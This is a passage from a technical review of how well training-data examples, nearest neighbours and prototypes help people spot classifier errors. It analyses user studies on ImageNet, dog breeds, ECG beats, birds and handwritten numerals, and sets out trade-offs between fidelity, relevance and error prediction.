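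The measure also counts a match whether or not the smaller model was right. A strong simulated user may therefore improve by working out the correct answers, as the ornithologist did. A single answer can also be an unreliable target. In one case from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), GPT-5.2's explanation was that its choice between two options was arbitrary. Checking that explanation would require asking the model the same question many times, which was not part of the paper's test.

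A good result with a simulated user shows that one particular learner could get useful information from the explanations. It doesn't show that a person would notice the same information or resist a persuasive but wrong explanation. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people became worse at detecting wrong answers as explanations became more convincing. A poor result is also inconclusive, since a different learner might have succeeded.

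Researchers would learn more about errors from simulated users by giving them the error-judgement task directly. The second model would receive the query, the output and the examples, and estimate the probability that the output is wrong. Researchers could compare its AUROC with the AUROC it reaches without examples, with random examples of the predicted class, and with the original model's confidence alone. The second model's own knowledge would help it in every condition, so researchers would credit the examples only with the improvement over the other conditions.

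## Whether people can use examples to spot errors

A simulated user can show that examples contain signs of an error, but only an experiment with people can show whether anyone notices them. In most such experiments, participants accept or reject a model's predictions. An explanation helps them tell correct predictions from wrong ones only if it widens the gap between how often they accept each kind. Someone who accepts 90% of correct predictions and 40% of wrong ones has a gap of 50 points, while someone who accepts everything, or who flips a coin, has a gap of zero. An explanation that makes people accept everything more readily will look helpful on correct predictions and harmful on wrong ones.

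### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested 320 lay participants on two tasks. One used photographs from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, many of them everyday objects, and the other used photographs of 120 dog breeds. Participants saw a photograph, a network's label for it and the network's confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw the photograph's three nearest neighbours, which the system retrieved only from training images of the predicted class. Three other groups also saw a heat map highlighting part of the photograph.

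The table shows the percentage of predictions that each group judged correctly, for ordinary photographs. (A third of the test images were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered them slightly to make the network fail.)

| Shown with the label | ImageNet, correct | ImageNet, wrong | Dogs, correct | Dogs, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 41.7 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89.3 | 63.3 | 79.6 | 33.0 |
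| Heat map (GradCAM) | 89.1 | 59.4 | 77.9 | 39.5 |
| Heat map (extremal perturbation) | 86.7 | 60.3 | 79.0 | 32.5 |
| Heat map that ignores the network | 83.8 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 46.2 |

On ImageNet, neighbours improved people's judgements of both correct and wrong predictions, and the gap between the acceptance rates for the two rose from 46 to 53 points. On dogs, neighbours led people to accept more predictions of both kinds, and the gap fell from 17 to 13 points. People who saw the heat map that ignores the network caught the most errors on dogs, but only because they rejected more predictions of both kinds, and their gap was 17 points, the same as with confidence alone.

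The harm on dogs is better established than the benefit on ImageNet. Each group judged roughly 300 to 350 wrong predictions on ordinary photographs, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 4 points, or more if we allow for differences between people. The 2.5-point gain on ImageNet is well below 4 points, while the 8.7-point loss on dogs is more than twice that figure.

Before each question, every participant, including those in the confidence group, saw a definition of the predicted class and three random training images from it. The experiment therefore has no condition without examples, and it measures what three nearest neighbours add to three random examples.

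Nguyen and colleagues also sorted the images by the network's confidence. The next table gives the percentage of wrong predictions that people rejected.

| Network's confidence in its wrong label | ImageNet, confidence only | ImageNet, neighbours | Dogs, confidence only | Dogs, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 78.6 | 88.6 | 67.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 59.2 | 55.0 | 32.8 | 24.6 |
| 0.8 or higher | 43.2 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 18.8 |

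The gain on ImageNet comes almost entirely from errors the network made with low confidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that the best confidence threshold for ImageNet was 0.55, and a program that rejects every label below it would catch all of these errors. People need the most help with high-confidence errors, and they missed more than half of those whether or not they saw neighbours.

Neighbours did help people accept correct low-confidence predictions, which the same program would reject. When the network's confidence was below 0.3 and its label was right, people shown neighbours accepted the label 83.9% of the time, compared with 75.5% for people shown only the confidence. The photographs in these cases often show a partly hidden or unusual object. In one, African hunting dogs were partly out of view, and the neighbours showed the same animals close up.

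The middle row is harder to interpret because some of the "mistakes" may have been reasonable. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the medium-confidence ImageNet photographs misjudged by people shown neighbours had debatable labels.

### Why similar classes reverse the effect

Because all the neighbours came from the predicted class, a user could spot an error only by seeing that they did not match the query photograph. When the network labelled a bee eater "lorikeet", the nearest lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the query lacked. But when it confused a mountain dog with a Gordon setter, the neighbours looked almost identical to the query, and someone who doesn't know the breeds would take them as confirmation of the network's label.

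Nearest-neighbour search makes this worse, because it selects the images of the wrong class that differ least from the query. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and the closest of 1,300 is typically about three standard deviations nearer than average. Suppose people notice a difference of 2 or more on some scale, and differences within a class have a standard deviation of 2. If lorikeets differ from the bee eater by 10 on average, the closest is about 3.5 away, which people would notice. If Gordon setters differ from the mountain dog by 7 on average, the closest is only about 0.5 away, too little to notice, although a random Gordon setter would usually have revealed the error. This could be why the confidence group, which saw only random examples, caught more errors on dogs, but the experiment did not test it.

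The results for adversarial images followed the same pattern. On ImageNet, people shown neighbours rejected 75.1% of the wrong labels, about four percentage points more than those shown confidence alone. On dogs, adding neighbours or a heat map tended to make people accept the wrong label more often.

### Examples from more than one class

If the problem is that all the neighbours come from the predicted class, a display that includes other classes should do better. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (Suresh, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) tested such a display with 11 physicians and three medical students. They had to classify single heartbeats from electrocardiograms as normal or as one of three types of abnormal beat. The interface retrieved the 50 nearest training beats from any class, showed how many belonged to each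 class, and let the user overlay the beats' curves on one plot.

The comparison interface showed the predicted class and its probability, and highlighted the parts of the curve that mattered most to the prediction. The highlights came from LIME, a method that approximates a model around one input with a simple linear model. Each interface showed 12 beats, four of which the model had misclassified. The table shows how often participants agreed with the model.

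| | Highlighted curve | Neighbours | Neighbours and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Wrong predictions | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlights, participants agreed with wrong predictions more often than with correct ones. Suresh and colleagues saw seven of the 14 begin with the right class and then persuade themselves that the model's wrong answer was correct. One participant was about to call a beat abnormal, saw that the model had called it normal, and found features of the curve to justify the model's answer. With neighbours, participants could check such a justification against real cases. One disregarded the normal neighbours, although they were the majority, because they had a feature called a P-wave that the query lacked. The editor in the last column let participants stretch or amplify the curve and see how the neighbours changed, but it did not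 lower agreement with wrong predictions further.

The 25-point drop in agreement with wrong predictions is large even for such a small group. It is about two and a half standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent. However, Suresh and colleagues chose the beats for each interface, and the errors in one set may have been easier to see. The study had no condition without an explanation, so part of the difference may come from highlights making people worse at spotting errors. Participants who were unsure also counted as not agreeing. They often asked for more information about the patient without naming the right class, and in a hospital an explanation may only need to prompt that request.

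Showing several classes doesn't always help, though. In Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, 160 participants predicted which of two labels a network would give to a photograph. For photographs that the network misclassified, the options were its wrong label and the true one. Some of these were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people classify easily but networks confidently misclassify. The examples were two training images from each class. A program selected them so that a simulated learner who saw them would choose the network's label with probability above 0.8.

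Folke and colleagues report their results as coefficients of a logistic regression. Converting these into percentages gives the accuracy of a typical participant:

| Photograph | No explanation | Examples | Heat maps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial, network wrong | 26 | 35 | 49 | 47 |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27 | 32 | 44 | 39 |
| Ordinary, network right | 97 | 88 | 95 | 88 |

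Without an explanation, people mostly assumed the network would be right. Examples made them predict its errors more often, by about ten points on adversarial photographs and five on ordinary ones. But examples also made people expect an error about nine points more often when there was none, so much of the apparent benefit looks like a general increase in doubt. Heat maps raised people's accuracy by 17 to 23 points when the network was wrong and lowered it by only about three points when the network was right, so they did help people tell errors from correct predictions.

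Adding examples to heat maps gave no further improvement. (The paper's text puts the benefit of heat maps on adversarial photographs at about four times that of examples, but the coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, make it about twice as large.)

In this simulation task, participants succeeded when they predicted the network's label, even if that label was wrong. The program chose the four images to lead a learner to that label, so the same images might have a different effect on someone deciding whether to accept it.

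### Prototypes

Some networks use prototypes to classify an input. These prototypes are more likely to be faithful explanations than neighbours found afterwards, but people may still be unable to use them to find errors.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested two such networks on photographs of birds. ProtoPNet adds up the similarities between parts of the photograph and small patches of training images, while ProtoTree checks for one patch after another in a decision tree. Fifty participants per method saw predictions with their explanations, but without species names, and said whether they believed the predictions. Two heat-map methods served as a comparison.

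| | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions with every method. ProtoPNet had the widest gap between belief in correct predictions and belief in wrong ones, so its prototypes carried some information about errors. With ProtoTree, belief was almost unrelated to whether the prediction was right. One reason may be that people did not see the similarities the network relied on. Their ratings of how well the patches matched the photograph had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's scores.

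Kim and colleagues left out a group without explanations because the species names were hidden, so its members would have had nothing to base their answers on. HIVE therefore measures how much an explanation conveys by itself. It doesn't show whether prototypes would help someone who can see the species name and knows something about birds.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that people differ too much when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE separates the prototypes by class and hides their activation values, though many of these networks don't reach decisions that way. These objections apply most directly to the similarity ratings. The share of wrong predictions that people believed is a simpler measure, but it too depends on how the interface presents the prototypes. Kim and colleagues had to simplify both networks considerably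 because the full explanations overwhelmed people in pilot tests.

Prototypes can also be artificial. For *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) had an image generator draw bees with features that an entomologist had named, such as fuzzy orange hair. The system used the network's hidden representation to compare these drawings with photographs of wild bees, then told users which features were present. Each participant identified ten bees with the help of the network's suggestions, two of which were wrong. People who saw the explanations agreed with 23.5% of the wrong suggestions, while people who saw only the suggestions agreed with 29.3%.

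Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people find wrong predictions, but the percentages correspond to only 16 of 68 answers and 24 of 82, and the difference of 5.7 points has a standard error of about 7. All the errors also came from the same four photographs. The result is slightly more encouraging because the explanation for each of these photographs matched the wrong species, so participants had to notice that it did not fit the bee. The paper doesn't report accuracy separately for correct suggestions, only an overall average of 8.24 right answers out of ten with explanations and 8.05 without.

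Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, studied simulation instead. Their prototype model classifies a film review, or a record of a person's income and background, by its closest prototype. It shows that prototype along with the words or features that made it similar. Students with some training in computer science or statistics took two tests:

- In the forward test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again.
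- In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, its true label and the model's output, and predicted the output for an edited version of the input. They then repeated this with an explanation of the original output in view.

Hase and Bansal balanced the inputs so that the model was wrong on half of them, so someone who always guessed the true label in the forward test would score 50%. Prototypes raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points in the counterfactual test and lowered it by 2.6 in the forward test. Only the increase was statistically significant (p = 0.032). Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when they are next to the input. In the forward test, people had to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

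The positive result is weaker than its p-value suggests. The two main tables contain 20 estimates for five explanation methods. Two of the estimates have p-values below 0.05, and one would be expected by chance even if no method worked. The balanced design prevents people from scoring well by assuming that the model is right, but the paper does not report accuracy separately for the model's errors, so it is unclear whether prototypes helped people more with errors or with correct outputs.

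### What participants already know

Participants' own ability affects how many errors they catch and what examples can add. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers two sets of handwritten digits, one in familiar Arabic numerals and one in the script of Kannada, an Indian language they were unlikely to read. Each digit came with the network's label and its three nearest neighbours, and participants rated on a five-point scale whether the label was correct.

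| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels that people identified as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels that people identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |

Unfamiliarity with the numerals impaired participants' judgments much more when the model's label was wrong than when it was correct. A person can accept a correct label just by seeing that the digit resembles its neighbours, but to reject a wrong one they have to know how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different numeral. Neither the three neighbours nor the one average image of each numeral that participants saw beforehand shows that limit. As with the dog breeds, a near match looks like confirmation that the label is right to someone who doesn't know the classes.

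Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not improve people's ability to identify errors in the unfamiliar script. However, everyone in their experiment saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether people would have caught more or fewer errors without them.

People who can do the task unaided don't need examples to find errors, but examples may still change how they see them. In *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*, Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021) ran three studies with Arabic numerals, comparing people who did and didn't see explanatory neighbours. The neighbours made errors seem "less incorrect", but didn't affect judgements of correct labels or raise trust in the system. According to Ford and Keane, people still recognised the errors as errors, so they would not necessarily have accepted more wrong labels. When the network labels a badly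 written 4 as a 9, the mistake may just seem more understandable beside three 9s of the same shape.

The physicians in the electrocardiogram study were between these two extremes. They knew which features distinguish the classes but often could not classify an individual beat with certainty. Examples may help such users most, because they know what to compare and can still learn from the comparison. The medical students, by contrast, often could not think of anything to test with the editor.

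Recognising a class's name may not be enough to spot errors, since people can know the words "Gordon setter" without being able to tell one from a similar dog. Nguyen and colleagues asked people before each question whether they knew the predicted class. When shown neighbours, people were right on 56.4% of dog photographs if they said they knew the breed and 57.8% if they said they didn't. These figures include adversarial images.

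A follow-up tested 11 machine learning researchers. Those shown neighbours judged 76.7% of ImageNet predictions correctly, compared with 68.0% for those shown a heat map. On the adversarial images, where every prediction was wrong, the neighbours group judged 47 of 64 correctly (73%) and the heat map group 32 of 46 (70%). Although these researchers understood how the explanations worked, neighbours had no clear advantage over heat maps for catching errors in this small sample.

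### How many errors the experiment contains

Researchers usually show participants far more errors than the model would make in use, because they would otherwise need many more participants to measure how often people catch errors.

| Experiment | Wrong predictions in the test | Model's usual error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, ImageNet | 67%, including adversarial images | 27% |
| Hase and Bansal, prototype model | 50% of original inputs | 18–19% |
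| Ford and Keane | 43% | about 4% |
| Suresh and colleagues | 33% | 1.7% |

The share of wrong predictions affects the overall score even if people's behaviour stays the same. On dog breeds, showing neighbours raised people's accuracy by 4.4 points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the model was wrong. If e is the share of wrong predictions, the overall change is 4.4(1 − e) − 8.7e, which is positive when e is below about one third. When Nguyen and colleagues reweighted their results to match the real mix of dog photographs, people with neighbours had the highest accuracy of any group, at 82.9%, even though this display was among the worst at helping people catch errors. A program that accepts or rejects labels by confidence alone scored 81.1%.

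Which result matters depends on how bad a missed error is. If accepting a wrong label is five times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the formula becomes 4.4(1 − e) − 5 · 8.7e, and showing neighbours helps overall only when fewer than about 9% of predictions are wrong. The network was above that threshold on the dog photographs, with about 23% of its predictions wrong.

A display that looks useful when a third of the predictions are wrong may mostly cause needless checks when hardly any are. Suppose the physicians used a model that is wrong on 1.7% of beats and agreed with it at the same rates as in the experiment. In 10,000 beats, they would fail to agree with about 88 of the 170 wrong predictions and about 2,950 of the 9,830 correct ones, so only 3% of their doubts would concern an actual error. The real share would probably be higher, since 89% of ordinary beats are normal and the experiment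 drew equally on all four classes.

People's behaviour also changes with the error rate. Kenny and colleagues varied it from 3% to 60% and found that errors reduced trust from about 3% onwards. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020), which reports two experiments with 349 people on the same kind of system, found that trust fell at just above 4%. Participants in most of the experiments in the table saw error rates many times higher, so they had good reason to be suspicious. Users of a model that is almost always right would probably check less carefully and catch a smaller share of its errors, with or without examples.

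### Why ratings of helpfulness mislead

People's own ratings are a poor guide to whether examples help them spot errors, though ratings are much easier to collect than test results. In Ford and Keane's experiment, when the model's label was wrong, people rated the neighbours as more helpful for Kannada numerals (3.71 out of 5) than for Arabic ones (3.49), although they caught 43% of the Kannada errors and 77% of the Arabic ones. Ratings were highest for correct labels, at 4.37 and 4.77. Ford and Keane suggest that people may call an explanation helpful because the judgement was easy.

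Hase and Bansal tested whether people's ratings of explanations were related to the accuracy of their individual predictions. People rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons for the model's output, and then predicted the output for the edited input. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and the range for the income data was almost the same. A modest connection is therefore possible, but there is no clear evidence of one. Prototypes had the lowest average rating of the five methods on the income data, even though they were the only method with a clear benefit in the counterfactual test across the two datasets combined.

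People's ratings of their own understanding are also unreliable. In HIVE, participants rated their understanding of the explanation method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after learning their scores. Several had expected to score higher, and none had expected to score lower. Participants also said they would choose a model without explanations over one with explanations only if it were 6 to 11 percentage points more accurate, even though they had believed more than half of the wrong predictions when shown explanations.

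## Where the three criteria conflict

In the dog-breed experiment, the system retrieved neighbours only from the predicted class. Every example therefore matched the prediction, but users could not see whether another class was just as close. Relevance and error prediction conflict in such cases, and fidelity conflicts with each of them for other reasons.

### A wolf labelled "dog"

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a wolf as "dog". Its five nearest training photographs, measured by distance between hidden representations, are, in order, a dog, a wolf, two dogs and another wolf. One system shows all five, while another shows only the three dogs.

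Both displays pass the identical class test, because the top example in each has the label that the model gave. Under a stricter test that requires every example to have that label, only the display of three dogs passes. If the nearer wolf had been slightly closer than the first dog, the display of all five would have failed even the ordinary test, because its top example would have been a wolf, which is the correct animal but not the label that the model gave.

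Hanawa and colleagues proposed the test to keep users from doubting correct predictions. Here the prediction is wrong, so the user needs to doubt it. A developer could run the test only on correct predictions, but the system can't identify those when it is in use. Any rule that removes wolves from the displays for correct predictions therefore also removes them when the prediction is wrong.

How much the two wolves reveal depends on how often wolves also turn up beside correct predictions. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the photographs it labels "dog". At least two of the five neighbours are wolves for 40% of these errors and for 8% of the correct predictions. Out of 1,000 "dog" predictions, that gives:

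| Neighbours | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two wolves | 40 | 72 | 36% |
| Fewer than two wolves | 60 | 828 | 7% |

A user who sees all five neighbours can tell a prediction with a 36% chance of being wrong from one with a 7% chance, while a user who sees only dogs has to assume a 10% chance every time. But 72 of the 112 warnings are false alarms, because a husky correctly labelled "dog" may have the same mix of neighbours. Hanawa and colleagues wanted to avoid such false alarms.

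One compromise is the rule Su and colleagues suggest for shortening a wrapper box's display, which requires most of the examples to match the prediction. With three photographs, the display would show a dog, a wolf and a dog.

### Rival classes and typical examples

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, tested a display that always includes rival classes. It shows the nearest training photograph from each of the model's five most probable bird species. A comparison group saw five photographs of the top species only. In both groups, lay participants saw the predicted species and the model's confidence in it, then accepted or rejected the prediction. Each of the 60 participants judged 30 photographs, about half of which the model had misclassified.

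| Examples | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the predicted species | 91.0% | 77.7% | 13.3 |
| One from each of five species | 79.8% | 50.7% | 29.1 |

Rival species made people more doubtful in general, but the gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong predictions more than doubled, so they became better at telling the two apart. The 27-point drop in acceptance of wrong predictions is about six standard errors, judging by the spread between participants.

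The labels alone could not have helped, because every display had five different species whether the model was right or wrong, so people had to compare the birds' appearance. The true species was probably among the five shown in most cases, because the classifier on which the system is built ranked it among the five most probable species for about 82% of the photographs it misclassified.

The drawback is that even a confident, correct prediction comes with four photographs of other species. The system is wrong on only 11.4% of photographs, so someone who accepted every prediction would be right 88.6% of the time. If people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would judge 76% of predictions correctly when shown rival species and 83% when not. Showing rival species gives a better overall result only if more than about 29% of predictions are wrong, or if accepting a wrong label is at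 least 3.2 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

One possible improvement is to show a rival only if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 1%. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues used this cut-off to speed up a program that compares the query with each candidate species. This reduced the comparisons per photograph from ten to about 2.5 and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 points. They did not test the cut-off with people. With the cut-off, confident predictions would have few rivals or none, but the number of species on the screen would partly repeat the confidence figure.

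Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, kept all the examples in the predicted class but chose more typical ones. Their method has three steps:

1. Build a prototype P of each class by taking the median of every pixel across the class's training images.
2. Use two feature attribution methods to find the regions of the image that matter most for the class. A mask Mᵢ selects each region.
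3. Show the three training images N of the predicted class with the lowest value of Σ ‖Mᵢ ⊙ (N − P)‖², which measures how far N differs from the prototype in those regions.

The query does not appear in this formula, so it affects the choice only through the predicted class and any earlier step that narrows the candidates. Two queries with the same predicted class could therefore get much the same examples.

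In the user study, 98 people judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong, for handwritten Kannada numerals. One group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw the feature-guided examples.

| | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided examples |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the query | 4.92 | 6.87 |
| Distance from the class prototype | 5.55 | 4.14 |
| Correctness rating (1 to 5), wrong predictions | 2.83 | 2.49 |
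| Correctness rating (1 to 5), correct predictions | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Accurate judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per judgement | 15.7 | 12.9 |

The feature-guided examples made people more critical of wrong predictions and hardly changed their ratings of correct ones. But these examples are less relevant by Nematov and colleagues' measure, the average similarity between the query and its examples. Both displays pass the class test, so the conflict in this experiment is between error prediction and similarity to the query.

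The result supports the earlier explanation of why neighbours failed on dog breeds, because typical members of the wrong class made the mismatch easier to see than the closest members did. Typical examples could also make people doubt a correct prediction for an unusual query, such as a partly hidden animal, but the ratings for these numerals show no such effect.

The experiment used only one dataset, of clean, centred digits. The median of photographs of birds in different poses would probably be a blur. The groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the system or in their ratings of how helpful the examples were.

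### What perfect agreement rules out

Fidelity and error prediction can conflict as a matter of logic. Take a k-NN classifier that stands in for a network, and suppose a program checks the network's predictions against it:

1. By the agreement score, the stand-in is perfectly faithful if it gives the same label as the network on every input.
2. The program flags a prediction as doubtful only when the two labels differ.
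3. With perfect agreement, the labels never differ.
4. The program therefore flags none of the network's errors.

Near-perfect agreement is almost as limiting. If the network is wrong on 5% of inputs and the stand-in disagrees with it on 1%, the disagreements can include at most a fifth of the errors. In a two-class task, exactly one of the two must be right whenever they disagree. If they are equally accurate, each is right in half of those cases. With both wrong on 5% of inputs, the results are:

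| Agreement | Network's errors flagged | Correct predictions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 99% | 10% | 0.5% |
| 96% | 40% | 2% |
| 92% | 80% | 4% |

A developer who raises agreement from 92% to 99% makes the stand-in more faithful and loses most of its value as a check.

The argument is valid, but step 2 considers only the stand-in's label and ignores its other outputs. In the wolf case, k-NN agrees with the network on "dog" by only three votes to two, and a program could treat that narrow margin as a warning. The Trust Score uses distances in a similar way.

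A stricter standard of fidelity removes much of this signal too. If the stand-in also matched the network's probabilities on every input, the stand-in's margin would rank predictions in the same order as the network's confidence, so it would have the same AUROC and add nothing to confidence.

Two inputs can get the same output and still lie at different distances from the training data, so distance may help predict errors that the output alone does not reveal. But a distance that reflects the network gives little weight to features the network ignores. Suppose the network calls a wolf a dog because it relies on fur colour and ignores the muzzle. A faithful distance would also ignore the muzzle and place the wolf close to grey dogs, so it would not show that the wolf is unusual.

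A person looking at the photographs can still see the muzzles. To someone who knows wolves, three grey dogs with short muzzles show both what the network treats as similar and a difference it misses. People can therefore find errors even when fidelity is perfect, if they know something that the network doesn't use. Such explanations are much less useful to people who can't tell the classes apart.

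A second model can also supply the missing knowledge. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues trained a comparator, a network that judges whether two photographs show the same species. Their system multiplies the classifier's probability for each candidate species by the comparator's score for the nearest photograph of that species. It corrected this error on a photograph of a lazuli bunting:

| Candidate | Classifier | Comparator | Product |
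|---|---|---|---|
| Indigo bunting | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Blue grosbeak | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Lazuli bunting | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

Over the whole test set, the product raised accuracy from 85.8% to 88.6%. Reordering the candidates by the comparator's scores alone gave 87.7%, but using cosine similarity in the classifier's own representation gave only 60.2%. The examples helped correct the classifier because the comparator had learned to detect differences that the classifier's own similarities didn't capture. For the same reason, the comparator's scores don't explain how the classifier produced "indigo bunting".

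### What a user can recognise

A relevant example shares features with the query that are recognisable to a user, while a faithful one shares the features that the network uses. If the network uses features that people can't see or wouldn't think of, a faithful example will look arbitrary to them, and an example that looks similar to the query will give them the wrong idea of how the network works.

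This conflict arises only when networks and people rely on different features, so its importance depends on how often they do. Sindlinger and colleagues found that in language models, influential sentences are relevant on average but often lack the property in question. *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) measured the consequences for people. Participants saw a photograph with one example from each of two classes and chose a class for it without seeing the model's prediction. The table shows how often they were right.

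| How the system chose the examples | Butterflies and moths | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest by the classifier's representation | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Nearest by a jointly trained representation | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The classifiers were right on about 97% of both kinds of image, but people who saw the images' nearest neighbours did little better than guessing. For butterflies and moths, people who saw random examples did clearly better than those who saw nearest neighbours.

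A developer could instead choose the examples with a second model that has learned human judgements of similarity. Liu and colleagues object that this would be "persuasion rather than justification" and could mislead people, because the model choosing the examples would not be the one that made the prediction.

Their solution is to train one network on both tasks. They showed people a reference image r and two others, and asked which looked more similar to r. If people chose a over b, the network incurs a penalty of

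max(d(r, a) − d(r, b) + 1, 0),

where d is the distance between representations. The penalty is zero only if b is at least one unit farther from r than a is. Training minimises a weighted sum of this penalty and the usual classification loss.

The examples in the last row of the table come from this joint network. They depend on the model that makes the predictions, and people can use them. But the developer has to replace the original network, so the method can't explain decisions the original has already made. The human judgements may also shape distances along directions that hardly affect the predicted class, so two images could be close even if the network classifies them for different reasons.

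The effect on supporting examples alone was small. When people compared two examples from the query's own class, they found the joint network's choice more similar to the query only 53% of the time for butterflies and moths and 52% for X-rays, and the X-ray result could easily be chance. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore probably came from better contrasting examples.

Higher fidelity scores also don't guarantee that an explanation is useful to people. The best evidence comes from heat maps. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments with 1,150 participants on three image tasks. Participants studied images with a network's predictions and one of six kinds of heat map, then predicted the network's output on new images without heat maps. The paper defines usefulness as their accuracy divided by that of people who had studied the same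 images without heat maps.

In one task, a network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background. The best heat maps made people about 34% more accurate at predicting its output. In another task, the network had misclassified half of the photographs of two kinds of fox, and none of the six methods helped.

Colin and colleagues measured fidelity by how sharply the network's score fell when they removed the pixels that a heat map marked as important. Across 18 combinations of method and task, this measure had a weak and possibly negative relationship with usefulness, though the negative direction is uncertain with so few combinations. Usefulness here means success at simulation, not at error judgement. The results show that a developer can't assume a more faithful explanation will help people more, and the same is likely true of examples.

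Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps fail when the highlighted parts of two classes look alike, because the maps show where the important features are but not what they are. Training examples can show what a feature looks like, but the dog-breed results suggest that this may not be enough when the classes are very similar.

### Whether to combine the criteria into one score

A single score can favour the wrong display, although it would make methods easy to rank. Liu and colleagues also tested "persuasive decision support", which shows the nearest example of the predicted class beside the farthest example of the other class. With the joint representation, people's accuracy rose from 95.3% to 97.8% on butterflies and moths, and from 79.1% to 90.0% on X-rays.

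This display has the best overall accuracy in the study. But it works by making the predicted class look like the obvious answer, so it pushes people towards the error when the prediction is wrong. The overall figure barely reflects this because the models are so rarely wrong. The original classifier got only one of the 40 photographs in the butterfly test set wrong. Liu and colleagues used the display to test their representations and advise against using it in practice.

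In a weighted average of relevance, fidelity and error prediction, a high score on one criterion can make up for a failure on another. Convincing examples that have nothing to do with the model could still get a fairly high average. The weights would also be arbitrary, because there is no natural way to convert between a rank correlation with retraining and a percentage of detected errors.

Combining results makes sense within error prediction, because a hospital or bank can estimate how bad a missed error is compared with a needless rejection. For the bird display with rival species, the result depended on whether a missed error was at least 3.2 times as bad as a needless rejection. Across the three criteria, it makes more sense to set a minimum for each criterion the purpose requires, and then choose the method that meets those minimums and does best on the most important criterion.

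### Priorities for different purposes

People differ in how much they need each of the three criteria. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024), in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, interviewed ten people who build or use machine learning systems in areas such as health care and recruitment. The users mainly struggled to know when to trust the system and had little interest in its training data. The developers reported that faulty data was often the main cause of errors.

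| Purpose | Most important | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging | Fidelity to the effect of changing the data | Resemblance to the query |
| Decision support | Error prediction | A full account of what caused the output |
| Crediting data sources | Fidelity to the effect of training on the data | Resemblance and error prediction |

A developer who is debugging usually knows that the prediction is wrong and wants to know what to change. In the wolf case, one of the three "dogs" may be a mislabeled wolf. An explanation that identifies that photograph is valuable even if it looks out of place beside the query.

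The right measure of fidelity depends on the change the developer is considering. Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues gave 31 developers a mock debugging tool that could show the effect of removing examples, relabelling them or giving them more weight. The developers had no clear favourite, and their choice depended on what they thought had caused the error. They preferred seeing ten examples to seeing one, and some might have wanted more, since ten was the maximum.

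Removing the examples that decide a prediction may also not be enough to change it. Su and colleagues' k-NN wrapper for toxic speech uses five neighbours per prediction, but they had to remove a median of 211 training texts to reverse a prediction.

In decision support, the user has to decide whether to accept the model's answer, so error prediction matters most. Relevance also matters, because people can't compare cases when they don't see the connection. Fidelity matters less if the examples are shown only as similar past cases, but it is essential if they are captioned as an explanation of why the model gave its answer.

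Sindlinger and colleagues mention paying the owners of training data, and such payments should depend on what the data contributed. A company that paid by resemblance would reward owners for documents that state facts the model learned elsewhere. Paying by the effect of removing each document alone would be unfair to owners of near copies. In the earlier example of a duplicated photograph, the two owners would receive credit for a total of 0.2, although the copies together raised the log-odds by 2.0.

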